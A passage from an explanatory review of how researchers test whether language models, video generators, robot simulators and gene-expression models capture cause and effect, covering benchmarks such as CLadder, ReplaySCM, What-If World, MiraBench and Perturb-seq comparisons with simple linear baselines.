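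The paper states that attention captures correlations, which support only the first level of Pearl's hierarchy, and that causal relations follow from them under further assumptions. A summary that Rohekar and colleagues wrote for general readers goes further and suggests that the networks could internalize the mechanics of the games. The experiments support the paper's more modest claim better. They show that clear structure is associated with legal moves and that the parts of the network carrying it matter. No experiment tests whether changing an early move changes the predictions as the graph implies.

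### What an edit to internal activity can establish

A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but the network may not use it in that form. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that a probe could read spatial information from the activity of BAGEL, a model that handles images and text, but that altering the corresponding activity had no specifically spatial effect. Editing is therefore stronger evidence than probing, especially when random edits of the same kind do little, as in the teleporting experiment.

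Editing a network's activity is an intervention on the network, so it shows that a certain pattern of activity affects the output, but not whether the world would respond in the same way. The Othello researchers could check the world's response because the rules of the game determine the legal moves for every altered board.

In the invented clinic, editing the network and changing the treatment would have opposite effects. Suppose a network has learned from the drug and recovery columns alone, and one pattern in its activity stands for "got the drug". Replacing this pattern with the one for "did not get it" would raise the predicted recovery rate from 58% to 72%. This edit would change the prediction every time, while random edits would not change it. Yet withholding the drug from everyone would lower the true recovery rate from 70% to 60%. Experiments on Othello and Manhattan could not have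 exposed this kind of error, because in those worlds nothing hidden influences both the moves and their results.

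## Testing large language models on cause and effect

The networks in the previous section learned from moves, orbits and invented records. Large language models learn from human writing, which often states what causes what. A model can answer a causal question correctly just because someone wrote the answer down, so a correct answer does not show that it could work out an effect nobody has described.

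*Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023), which draws on an interview with Pearl, describes how he gave ChatGPT a puzzle from the popular book *The Book of Why* (2018). Two soldiers shoot a prisoner on a captain's signal, and the question is whether the prisoner would have lived if one of them had held fire. After some prompting, ChatGPT correctly answered that the other soldier's shot would have been enough to kill him. The question belongs to the highest level of Pearl's hierarchy, but the puzzle had been in print for five years, so ChatGPT may have learned the answer from its training text.

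### The causal parrots dispute

In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue that language models recite causal knowledge. Their main example is that temperature falls with altitude. A researcher can infer this from measurements, given suitable assumptions, or read it in an encyclopedia. A language model does something like reading it, because it learns which answers tend to follow which questions. This is a correlation between pieces of text, but when the text is about causes, it can produce a correct causal answer. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that language models answer causal questions correctly only when their training data contained the relevant causal fact. Such a model would also repeat common but false causal claims.

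Pearl drew a more favorable conclusion from the presence of causal facts in text. In the interview with Mackenzie, he said that the restrictions of the causal hierarchy no longer hold for models trained on text, because text may contain information about interventions and counterfactuals. He compared this to learning from teachers who had learned from books. But he still denied that ChatGPT had a causal model of its own, and expected it to need prompting from scratch on a problem about inoculations with the same structure as the firing squad problem. Also in 2023, according to *Evidence-Type Competition*, Kıcıman and colleagues reported strong scores for GPT models on causal common sense.

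The two sides are closer than the word "parrot" suggests. Zečević and colleagues count a model as causal with respect to a question about an intervention if it answers correctly, wherever the answer came from. A doctor choosing an established drug may need only a trial result that the model has memorized. The disagreement matters for systems that no text describes, and good scores on familiar facts cannot resolve it.

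Zečević and colleagues asked language models unfamiliar questions, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-3 got 45% of these chains right. Worked examples in the prompt raised that to 100%, though always answering "yes" would have scored 75%. GPT-4 needed no examples, but an earlier version of the questions was already online when OpenAI trained it. Of another 15 chains, some with invented words such as "Quab", GPT-4 got 13 right without examples and all 15 with them. These results are harder to explain as recall of facts, although the examples showed the model how to proceed.

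### CLadder

Jin and colleagues released CLadder in 2023 to test causal inference separately from causal knowledge. Its 10,112 yes-or-no questions cover all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy. Each question describes a causal graph in words and usually gives some probabilities. Some use nonsense words so that a model cannot rely on knowledge of the world. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that CLadder does not test whether a model can decide which causal assumptions to make, because the questions supply everything needed for the inference.

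In one question, talent and hard work both directly affect admission to elite institutions, and their correlation among admitted students is −0.66. The model must decide whether talent affects hard work. The correct answer is no. Admitted students who lack talent tend to have worked hard, so selection alone can produce the correlation.

In 2023, GPT-4 scored 70.4% with a prompt that led it through the steps of the inference. *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2025) tested 32-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which reason at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1 scored 78% on its own and 87% after the two models debated each other, while Qwen3 went from 84% to 89%.

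In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) used CLadder's program to generate 9,866 new questions. They compared language models with a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. The forest learned from other CLadder questions and used only surface features, such as a question's length, certain words and a few of its numbers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

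| System | All questions | Questions like the admissions example | Counterfactuals in deterministic systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86.8 | 100.0 | 48.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 71.0 | 62.5 | 67.1 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 81.4 | 56.9 | 70.1 |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 94.7 | 94.5 | 94.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning | 93.5 | 69.7 | 93.4 |

The forest succeeds because the questions contain shortcuts. For questions like the admissions example, the correct answer is always no when the question is "does X affect Y" and always yes when it is "does X not affect Y". In questions about average effects, comparing the first two probabilities almost always gives the right answer.

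Clarke and colleagues conclude that the language models probably learned these shortcuts from CLadder data in their training text. When the researchers deleted the background conditions and the causal graph, accuracy fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted probabilities needed for the calculation, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

These deletions show that many questions are easy to guess, but not that the models guess when they have all the information. Suppose a question gives a recovery rate of 20% without a drug and omits the rate with it. A careful reasoner who must answer yes or no should guess that the drug helps, since most possible rates are above 20%, and will often be right. The last column of the table also suggests that shortcuts don't explain all of the models' results, because the forest did no better than chance there, while GPT-5.5 rose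 from 70% to 94% when it reasoned first.

Other results do suggest that the models use fragile methods. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 runs, then got it wrong almost every time after the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working". On CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions, every GPT model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 48% and 53%, where chance is 50%. The random forest scored 79%. It is odd that the GPT scores did not improve over three years of progress. The prompt required a one-word answer, which may be part of the reason.

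High CLadder scores are therefore poor evidence of general causal reasoning, though the shortcuts do not explain all of the high scores. Clarke and colleagues tested only OpenAI's models and some open-weight ones, none newer than GPT-5.6.

### Corr2Cause

Jin and colleagues' second benchmark, Corr2Cause, reverses the task. Each item lists which variables are correlated and which are independent, then proposes a causal relation. The model must decide whether that relation holds in every causal graph that fits the list.

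*Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) gives the example of a hypothesis that C and D have at least one common effect. An invented premise might be that C and D are each correlated with E but independent of each other. If E caused both, or lay on a causal path between them, C and D would normally be correlated. With no hidden causes, E must therefore be their common effect, and the hypothesis is true. The hypothesis would be false if C and D were correlated, and independent only among cases with the same value of E.

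About 85% of the benchmark's hypotheses are false, so a model could reach 85% accuracy by rejecting all of them. Researchers therefore report F1, which combines the share of a model's "true" answers that are correct with the share of true hypotheses it identifies. Random guessing scores about 20 out of 100, and GPT-4 scored 29. A smaller model trained on the benchmark scored 95 but fell to 55 when the researchers paraphrased the questions, so it had learned the wording more than the method.

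The reasoning models of early 2025 did much better without such training. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar gave them a prompt outlining a standard algorithm for recovering causal graphs. DeepSeek-R1 scored 65 and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 66. The scores rose to 80 and 84 when each of the algorithm's four stages had its own prompt. The models could carry out most of a causal method that someone had chosen for them. Corr2Cause scores for newer models are hard to find, so the scores given here should not be taken as current limits.

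### ReplaySCM

A language model can answer a yes-or-no question correctly by luck or through a shortcut. *ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) instead requires it to produce a complete causal model. The benchmark has 1,300 items, each based on a system of 6 to 10 variables that are either 0 or 1. Three of the variables are roots, which no other variable in the system affects. A logical formula determines the value of each of the others.

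The language model usually receives 8 to 11 tables of results. Some tables involve no intervention, and in others the program set one or more variables from outside. The model must write a formula for every variable that is not a root, using the operations "not", "and", "or", "exclusive or" and "if and only if". A program then runs the formulas under the interventions in the tables and under eight more that the model has not seen. It holds the variables that were set from outside at their assigned values, copies the other roots from the table, calculates everything else and compares the results. Formulas that differ from the originals get full credit if they produce the same results.

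An invented item with three variables shows the reasoning involved. R is the only root.

| Intervention | R | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A set to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first two rows all three variables move together, so A could copy B, B could copy A, or both could copy R. In the fourth row, R is 1 but setting A to 0 makes B 0, so B depends on A. Loops are not allowed, so A cannot also depend on B and must equal R, as in the first two rows. In the fifth row A is 1 and B is 0, so B does not just copy A. The only formula that fits is B = R AND A.

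If the unseen intervention sets B to 1, A will still equal R under the correct rules. A model that had written A = B would wrongly predict that A is always 1.

Memorized facts don't help with such an item. The program draws the formulas at random and shuffles the variable names, so no text describes how X4 affects X7. A model could still learn from the public program what typical formulas look like, but not which ones produced a given set of tables. Guessing is also almost certain to fail, because one set of formulas must reproduce dozens of results.

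Batzoglou tested nine language models. The table shows the percentage of items on which each model reproduced all the results it was shown, and the percentage on which it also reproduced all the unseen ones. In the "order given" version, the prompt lists the variables so that causes come before effects. Each version has 250 items.

| System | Order given: seen | Order given: seen and unseen | Order hidden: seen | Order hidden: seen and unseen |
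|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61 | 34 | 63 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 | 29 | 42 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39 | 26 | 18 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36 | 15 | 30 | 10 |
| Grok 4.20 | 33 | 16 | 23 | 10 |
| Grok 4 | 30 | 15 | 21 | 8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 12 | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Symbolic search program | 98 | 60 | 90 | 54 |

The last row of the table above shows the results of a conventional program that searches for formulas matching the tables it is given. It failed on many unseen interventions because sometimes more than one set of formulas fit those tables. In the three-variable item, for example, B = A would fit equally well if its last two rows were missing. Batzoglou therefore made a version of 100 items with extra tables that ruled out every alternative found. In that version, any language model's answer that fit all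 the seen results also fit all the unseen ones. The fairest comparison is therefore on the seen results, where GPT-5.4 matched 61% and the search program 98%.

Most mistakes concerned which variables affect which. When the order was hidden, GPT-5.4 found most of the direct causes, but its complete list was right in only 28% of items. When the list was right, its formulas fit all the seen results 96% of the time. GPT-5.4 did much worse when it wasn't told which variables were roots, matching all the seen results in 8% of items, compared with 95% for the search program.

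Language models did far better when they were given a working causal model. In another task, Batzoglou supplied one and asked for a different causal model that also fit the tables, plus an intervention that would distinguish them. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 95% of these items with the order hidden, although it had solved only 11% of the underlying problems from scratch. This ability would help in designing intervention tests.

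These results count against the strict form of the parrots conjecture. GPT-5.4 found working rules for about three in ten systems that no text had described, so it can sometimes work out new effects from experimental results. But the systems were simple. Their formulas had no randomness, they had no hidden common causes, and the prompt supplied the experiments. Success on these systems does not show that a model would notice the missing severity column in the clinic's records.

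The logged runs behind the scores date from February to April 2026, and Batzoglou's tables do not include GPT-5.5 or any later OpenAI model. The models could not use tools, whereas a model that can run code could write its own search program. *CausalDS* (2026), which tests models as data-analysis agents on causal questions, includes newer models. On one of its task sets, the pass rate was 81.0% for GPT-5.5 and 96.1% for GPT-6.

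## Testing video generators and robot simulators

Unlike the language models above, which produced words or formulas, video generators and robot simulators produce pictures of what happens next. A picture can be convincing even if the action had no influence on it. Suppose a generator receives a photograph from a car's dashboard and the instruction "brake hard", and produces a clip of the car slowing smoothly to a stop. That clip alone doesn't show whether the instruction affected it. If the generator produces almost the same clip for "brake gently", the instruction made no difference, and a planner can't use the clips to choose how hard to brake.

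### One frame, two instructions

In *What-If World*, Cai, Song and colleagues (2026) built 319 tests of this kind. Each starts from a real frame in nuScenes, a set of driving recordings, or DROID, a set of robot-arm recordings, taken just before the action begins, when either result is still possible. Each test pairs the frame with two prompts that describe the same camera and scene but differ in one physical detail, such as how hard a car brakes. Neither prompt mentions the result.

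In one pair, a car follows a yellow cab at the same speed. One prompt tells the car to keep its speed, and the other tells it to brake sharply, which should widen the gap. A judge answers yes or no to questions like these:

| Score | Each video alone | The two videos together |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence | Does the car do what the prompt says? | Do the two actions visibly differ, in the right direction? |
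| Physics | Do the vehicles move without jumping or warping? | Do the videos match until the braking starts, then separate as physics requires? |
| Environment | Do the road, the camera and the other vehicles stay stable? | Is the background the same in both? |
| Outcome | Not scored | Is the gap to the cab wider after braking? |

One generator made the gap shrink when the car braked. Its video of the car at constant speed looked reasonable, so only comparing the two videos revealed the reversal. The cause may be similar to the one in the siren example, since drivers in real recordings often brake hard because the car ahead is getting closer. Cai and colleagues did not test that explanation.

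The table shows how nine generators did. The paired score is the average of the four checks in the last column above.

| Generator | Single-video score | Paired score | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | 69.0% | 51.7% | 45.1% |
| Veo 3.1 | 68.9% | 50.9% | 44.8% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 69.5% | 41.8% | 32.0% |
| Kling 3.0 | 62.0% | 38.6% | 21.0% |
| Cosmos-Predict2 (open) | 50.8% | 32.9% | 14.7% |
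| Seedance 1.5 | 52.7% | 32.4% | 26.0% |
| Wan 2.2 (open) | 46.1% | 28.4% | 17.2% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 (open) | 51.7% | 27.0% | 10.7% |
| CogVideoX 1.5 (open) | 34.2% | 22.7% | 11.3% |

No generator's paired score exceeded 52%, and the four open models averaged 27.8%. Even these figures overstate performance. A generator that produced the same flawless video for both prompts would pass the environment check every time and fail the other three, giving it a paired score of 25%, only slightly below the open models' average. It would score zero in the outcome column, where the open models average about 13%.

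Cai and colleagues stress that paired scoring finds failures that single-video scoring misses. For example, HunyuanVideo 1.5 passed the physics check on 64.4% of single videos but only 12.2% of pairs. However, in the 314 cases where both videos passed every single-video check, the outcome was wrong only 8.3% of the time. Most wrong outcomes therefore came with a fault that was visible in one of the videos, often that the car or arm had not carried out the instruction. The remaining cases are the dangerous ones for a planner, because neither video has a visible fault.

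### Force and friction

The generators handled some physical changes much better than others. On average, the nine generators produced the right outcome in 40.4% of pairs that changed the force or degree of an action, but in only 14.2% of pairs that changed surface friction. The average was 30.9% for changes in where an action took place, 23.9% for material or weather, 15.5% for obstacles and object mass, and 15.3% for timing.

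Cai and colleagues suggest that the generators respond to what is visually prominent. Pairs contrasting a gentle start with a full-power start, which look very different and are common in driving footage, had the highest outcome score of any subgroup, 75.4%. A light cup and a heavy block may look much alike before anyone pushes them, and pairs that changed mass had the lowest score, 7.4%. But visibility cannot be the whole explanation, because in one friction pair a generator drew the snow correctly, yet the car stopped in about the same distance as on a dry road. In a timing pair, a robot hand closed in mid-air before reaching a marker but still picked it up.

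Success on one action was also a poor predictor of success on a similar one. Grok Imagine got the outcome right in 83% of pairs about speeding up behind another car and in none of the pairs about braking behind one. Each group had 18 scenes.

### The judge and the prompt as sources of error

The judge was a model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It agreed with human labels on 82.3% of decisions in a sample, while people agreed with each other on 84.0%. That is accurate enough to distinguish a result of 52% from one of 28%, but not to rank Grok Imagine against Veo 3.1. Cai and colleagues also generated only one video per prompt, which is too few to show how reliably a generator responds.

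Text is an imprecise way to intervene. "A gentle, slow-speed crawl" does not specify a speed, so the test can check the direction of a change but not its size. A reworded prompt may also suggest other changes, as a higher price did for the simulated supermarket customers. The environment check detects these only if they are visible. For some pairs, the researchers also edited the first frame, for example by adding snow, because the original photograph contradicted one of the prompts.

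A low score can also mean that the generator cannot draw the result. Cai and colleagues checked this by stating the result in Grok Imagine's prompts, for example that the gap to the car in front increases. Its outcome score rose only from 45.1% to 52.0%, so much of the failure remained even when the generator no longer had to work out what would happen. Either kind of failure misleads a planner, but the score reflects the generator's ability to draw the result as well as its causal knowledge.

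### Actions that should fail

Many robot simulators take motor commands as input, which avoids the ambiguity of words. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, used such commands to test for optimism bias, a simulator's tendency to show success after an action that should fail. They start with commands that complete a task and alter them so that the task should fail. Write o₀ for the first frame, g for the goal and a⁻ for the altered commands. Let Y(v, g) be 1 if a video v shows the goal achieved and 0 if it does not. The optimism bias of a simulator W is then

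OB(W) = E[Y(v, g)], where v is drawn from p_W(v | o₀, a⁻, g).

The average covers scenes, tasks and alterations for which the true result is failure. A simulator that shows success after 30 of 40 such commands has an optimism bias of 0.75. Yang and colleagues report 1 − OB(W) as "failure preservation", which would be 25% here.

There are six alterations. In three of them, the robot's hand closes at half strength, lets go while carrying the object, or opens too early because its movements run ahead of the arm's. In the other three, the arms shake during contact, the wrists tilt by about 46 degrees, or the arm moves 30% too far on its approach.

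Yang and colleagues trace the bias to training data in which robots nearly always succeed, because the people who collect demonstrations discard failures or never record them. They propose that a simulator trained on such data behaves roughly like this:

p_W(v | o₀, a) ∝ p_prior(v | o₀) · p_residual(v | o₀, a).

The first factor reflects what usually follows such a scene, and the second reflects what the action adds. Suppose that 95% of recordings that begin with a hand above an apple end with the apple in a crate. The first factor then gives odds of 19 to 1 for success. If a weak grip shifts the odds towards failure by a factor of five, they become 19 to 5, and the simulator will still show success in 79% of runs. If the recordings contained no failures, the simulator would have no examples from which to learn what a weak grip does. The formula is a hypothesis, since Yang and colleagues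 did not measure the two factors separately.

The main results cover 12 configurations. "Task completion" is the share of unaltered inputs for which the video shows the task finished. "GR1" marks models trained further on demonstrations for the GR-1, a humanoid robot.

| Simulator | Input | Task completion | Failure preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo 2B | Commands | 14.0 | 48.7 |
| DreamDojo-GR1 2B | Commands | 92.0 | 23.1 |
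| DreamDojo 14B | Commands | 18.0 | 12.8 |
| DreamDojo-GR1 14B | Commands | 92.0 | 12.8 |
| Cosmos-GR1 2B | Commands | 68.0 | 17.5 |
| Cosmos-GR1 14B | Commands | 54.0 | 15.4 |
| Cosmos-GR1 14B | Text | 76.0 | 30.8 |
| Wan 2.1 14B | Text | 58.0 | 87.2 |
| Wan 2.2 5B | Text | 92.0 | 56.4 |
| Happy Horse | Text | 96.0 | 56.4 |
| WanX | Text | 70.0 | 46.2 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | Text | 100.0 | 35.9 |

Further training on mostly successful demonstrations raised the 2-billion-parameter DreamDojo's task completion from 14 to 92 but lowered its failure preservation from 48.7 to 23.1. Testing only ordinary tasks would have shown the improvement and missed the decline. In the 14-billion-parameter version, completion rose just as sharply and failure preservation stayed at 12.8. The percentages fit counts out of about 40 videos per simulator, which would give the 26-point fall a margin of error of about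 20 points either way.

The scoring adds another uncertainty. An open vision-language model compares seven late frames from the ordinary video with the corresponding frames from the altered one, and decides whether the object is in the same place or state. If most frames match, the pair counts as optimistic. This works when the ordinary video shows success, but DreamDojo 2B completed only 14% of its tasks before the further training, so in most of its pairs the ordinary video showed a failure. If the altered video also showed a failure, the pair would count as optimistic when the two failures looked the same and as a preserved failure when they differed. This makes DreamDojo 2B's starting score of 48.7 hard to interpret.

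#### The simulators that preserved failures

Wan 2.1 preserved 87.2% of failures. Wan 2.2 and Happy Horse preserved 56.4% while also completing more than 90% of ordinary tasks, so a model can have a high success rate and still preserve some failures. But these models take text prompts that describe the failure. One prompt has the robot try to lift an apple with "only 0.1 newton of grip force", and another has it let go before reaching the crate. A model given such a prompt has to depict the failure, whereas a model given joint positions has to predict that the apple will fall. Cosmos-GR1 14B, which Yang and colleagues tested both ways, scored 15.4 with commands and 30.8 with text.

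The two Wan models also had no training on robot demonstrations. This fits the idea that successful demonstrations cause the bias, but the difference in input could also explain their scores. Happy Horse's score is less certain than the others because, in a check against human labels, the judge detected only a third of its optimistic videos. Across all the models in that check, the judge's labels matched the human labels 87.8% of the time.

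The test also assumes that every altered command would fail on a real robot. Yang and colleagues argue this from the mechanics of each task but have no recordings of a robot executing the altered commands. A half-strength grip might still hold a light object, and a video showing success would then be correct.

### The right spread of results

Some actions have several possible results. A planner comparing a safe option with a gamble needs an estimate of how often the gamble succeeds, which one accurate video of a success does not show. In *PAWBench*, Pu, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether generators produce the possible results in the right proportions. They gave 11 generators 50 scenes and made 50 videos of each scene from the same picture and prompt.

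In half of the scenes, such as a coin toss or a spinning wheel, the true probabilities are known. Pu and colleagues scored these by total variation distance. For example, a generator whose coin lands heads 70% of the time instead of 50% is 20 points off. The generators were 31.2 points off on average. A perfect generator would also be somewhat off by chance, but its average was below 9.22 points in 99% of simulations. The most accurate generator, Cosmos 3 Super, was 20.5 points off, but a fifth of its scenes had too few readable videos to score. In the other scenes, such as flipping a bottle, the possible results are known but their probabilities are not, and the generators produced between 42% and 72% of the possible results on average.

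These scores cover one action at a time, so Pu and colleagues also made paired changes. Tilting a pencil before it falls should change the direction it falls, but the generated results changed too little. Adding text to a Galton board, in which balls drop through rows of pegs, should not change where the balls land, but it did. The second case would pass a test that only checks whether a generator responds to its input.

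Pu and colleagues also trained five copies of Wan 2.2 on videos of falling pencils, using a different share of left falls for each copy. An upright pencil should fall left half the time, and a pencil leaning left should always fall left. The table shows how far each copy was from these rates, in percentage points.

| Left falls in training | Upright pencil | Left-leaning pencil |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.3 | 41.3 |
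| 0% | 50.0 | 97.2 |
| 20% | 17.6 | 50.0 |
| 50% | 23.5 | 18.9 |
| 80% | 48.0 | 0.0 |
| 100% | 50.0 | 0.0 |

When 80% of the falls in the training data were to the left, the model simulated the leaning pencil perfectly, but it also made the upright one fall left almost every time. Training had changed how often pencils fell left in general, and no mixture of training data taught the model how tilt affects the fall. Adding failures to a robot simulator's training data could cause the same problem by making failure more common after careful commands as well as careless ones.

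Pu and colleagues also found a problem like the one seen when the result was added to Grok Imagine's prompts. Four generators produced the desired result only 38% to 58% of the time when the prompt named it. Gemini 3.5 Flash labelled the videos automatically, and its labels matched people's on 81.3% of the videos where both gave a clear answer.

### Playing videos backwards

*YoCausal* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests video generators for causal understanding without changing any action. It uses 1,232 real videos, each played forwards and backwards. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from videos, and it generally makes larger errors on videos to which it assigns lower probability. The researchers added identical noise to both versions of each video and recorded how often the error was larger for the reversed one. A model that could not distinguish forward from reversed videos would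 score 50%.

A model might recognize reversed videos just from the way people walk or water flows. Xie and colleagues therefore used a vision-language model to separate videos with an obvious cause and effect, such as a hammer breaking a vase, from videos without one, such as a car cruising along a highway. Their causal index measures how much more often a model prefers the forward version in the first group than in the second, so rates of 70% and 60% give an index of 10 points. Some of the 13 open models they tested showed signs of being more sensitive to reversal in the causal videos. Larger models did better, but all of them did much worse than people.

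This tests expectation, which belongs to the level of seeing in Pearl's hierarchy. Xie and colleagues note that they mean cause and effect in the everyday sense and are not testing formal interventions. A model can learn from the frequency of events alone that broken vases never reassemble. Similarly, a model of the clinic's records could assign a very low probability to a patient recovering before falling ill, and still predict that a helpful drug does harm.

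### Physical knowledge inside the models

There is evidence that video models contain more physical information than is visible in their videos. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) examined three diffusion models, which generate a video by removing noise in steps. They ran these steps backwards on real test videos to recover the corresponding internal activity. They did this in part to test whether a simple linear probe could tell from that activity if a clip was physically possible.

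The probe was right on 81.3% of clips on average for a Wan model with 1.3 billion parameters. The same kind of probe reached 71.4% on V-JEPA 2. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) explains that V-JEPA 2 learns by predicting its own internal description of missing or future parts of a video. The probe did no better than chance on the compressed video that the diffusion models receive as input, so the models had made the information readable.

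How easily physical information can be read from a video model depends on the task and the probe. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports that on one benchmark, linear probes of the V-JEPA family got 43% to 48% of paired questions right, while probes that could combine information across time got more than 93%. When a probe does more computation of its own, its success is weaker evidence that the model had already computed the answer.

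These findings are consistent with the failures in *What-If World* and *MiraBench*. A gentle stop and a hard stop are both physically possible, so a model can represent both as plausible and still produce the wrong one for the instruction. To choose correctly, it must link the action to its result, and a probe for plausibility does not test that link. The model may also not use the information a probe can read, as with BAGEL's spatial information. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) points out the same limit.

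Esmati and colleagues intervened on the network as well as reading its internal signals. They added noise to one part at a time while it generated a video, then used their probes to measure whether the video had become less plausible. This can locate the parts that matter for plausible motion. To find out whether a model connects actions with results, researchers would have to change its internal signal for, say, braking force and check whether the car in the video stops in the right distance.

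## Tests against measured interventions in cells and climate

Nobody ran the altered commands in *MiraBench* on a real robot, so the claim that they would fail rested on mechanical reasoning. Biologists can check a model's predictions directly by turning down a gene in thousands of living cells and measuring what happens. Climate scientists cannot rerun the Earth with warmer oceans, but they can impose the warming on a trusted physical model and see whether a learned simulator responds in the same way.

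### Turning genes down and up

A cell uses a gene by copying it into RNA. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts these copies for each gene in each of thousands of cells. Several research groups have trained large networks on such counts from millions of cells, most of which nobody had altered. These data show which genes are active together, but they don't by themselves show which genes control which others.

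Perturb-seq experiments measure how cells respond to interventions on their genes. Researchers use CRISPR, a molecular tool that can target a chosen gene, to turn the gene down (CRISPR interference) or up (CRISPR activation), and then sequence the cells' RNA. Each cell receives a largely random change, so the experiment resembles a randomized trial with hundreds of treatments. Sequencing destroys the cell, so researchers usually compare averages over groups of cells.

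### Seven deep models and two simple baselines

In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven models on such experiments. Five of them (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) were foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. The other two, GEARS and CPA, were smaller networks designed to predict the effects of perturbations. scBERT, Geneformer and UCE were not designed for this task, so the researchers added a linear step that converted their internal descriptions of a cell into gene activity.

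The first test concerned pairs of genes. In an existing dataset, experimenters had turned up 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes in K562 cells, a line of human leukemia cells. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues trained the models further on all 100 single changes and 62 of the pairs, and had them predict the other 62 pairs. They did this five times with different random splits. The error was the distance between predicted activity ŷ and measured activity y, on a logarithmic scale, over the 1,000 genes that are most active in untreated cells:

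error = √( Σ_g (ŷ_g − y_g)² ).

One baseline always predicts no change from untreated cells. The other adds the two single effects. If y_∅ is the activity in untreated cells, and y_A and y_B are the activities after turning up gene A or gene B alone, the additive prediction for the pair is

ŷ = y_A + y_B − y_∅.

An invented example with three measured genes shows how this works.

| Measured gene | Untreated | A up | B up | Additive prediction | Measured with both up |
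|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

For gene 1, A adds 1.0 and B adds 0.5, so the prediction is 2.0 + 1.0 + 0.5 = 3.5. The additive baseline's error over the three genes is √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.4²) = 0.42. Predicting no change gives √(1.4² + 0.7² + 0.4²) = 1.62.

All seven models had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline. The ranking held for other sets of genes and for a measure based on correlation. The baseline used only data on single changes, while the models were trained on the same data plus 62 pairs.

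A deep model might still be useful for cases where the separate effects don't add up, which biologists call genetic interactions. Gene 3 in the table is an example, because the pair lowers it by 0.4 instead of the expected 0.8. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a pair and a measured gene, about 4%. They counted a model as predicting an interaction wherever its prediction was far enough from the additive one. The no-change baseline therefore counts as predicting an interaction for gene 3, since 3.0 is far from 2.2, but also for genes 1 and 2, where there is hardly any. No model was better than this baseline at finding interactions.

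For most genes, scGPT, UCE and scBERT made the same prediction regardless of which genes the experimenters had turned up. These models behaved like the invented clinic simulator whose predictions did not depend on the drug.

### Genes that nobody had changed before

In the second test, the models had to predict the effect of turning down a gene that had not been perturbed in the training data. The test used three datasets, two from K562 cells and one from RPE1, another human cell line. The researchers could not add known effects here, so they used two other baselines. One always predicts the average result of all the perturbations in the training data. The other is a linear model that describes each measured gene and each perturbation by ten numbers and fits a table of weights linking them. GEARS and the foundation models in this test did not consistently beat either baseline.

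Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues then extracted what some of the models had learned about genes and put it into the linear model, which then predicted as well as or better than scGPT and GEARS themselves. The only approach that consistently beat all the others was a linear model that used data from a separate set of intervention experiments to describe each perturbation. Training on millions of observed cells helped only a little more than random numbers would have, while training on interventions clearly helped. The limits of learning from passive data would suggest this result, although the intervention data also resembled the test data more closely in other ways.

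The researchers invited the models' developers to review their code, which makes a simple mistake in running the models less likely. But they used only four datasets, and they did not remove perturbations that failed to change their target gene. Such a perturbation is not an intervention on that gene, so its measured result is a poor standard for judging a model's prediction.

### What the score rewards

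An average that ignores the action is surprisingly hard to beat. Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity by Design*, attribute this partly to the scores used. A common score, Pearson delta, is the correlation between the predicted and measured changes from untreated cells. Suppose that turning down any gene raises gene 1 by 1 and lowers gene 2 by 1, perhaps because the procedure stresses the cell. One perturbation also raises gene 3 by 0.4 and leaves gene 4 unchanged, so its measured changes are (1, −1, 0.4, 0). If the average over all perturbations is (1, −1, 0, 0), predicting it gives a correlation of 0.97 but misses the rise in gene 3, the only effect specific to this perturbation.

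Ordinary squared error can also hide a perturbation's effect, because most perturbations strongly affect only a few of the thousands of measured genes and the rest add noise. Mejia and colleagues showed this by using half of the cells that had received each perturbation to predict the other half. This is nearly a repeat of the experiment, so a good score should rank it first. In one dataset, where each half had only 32 cells, it ranked last on ordinary squared error, behind the average of all perturbed cells.

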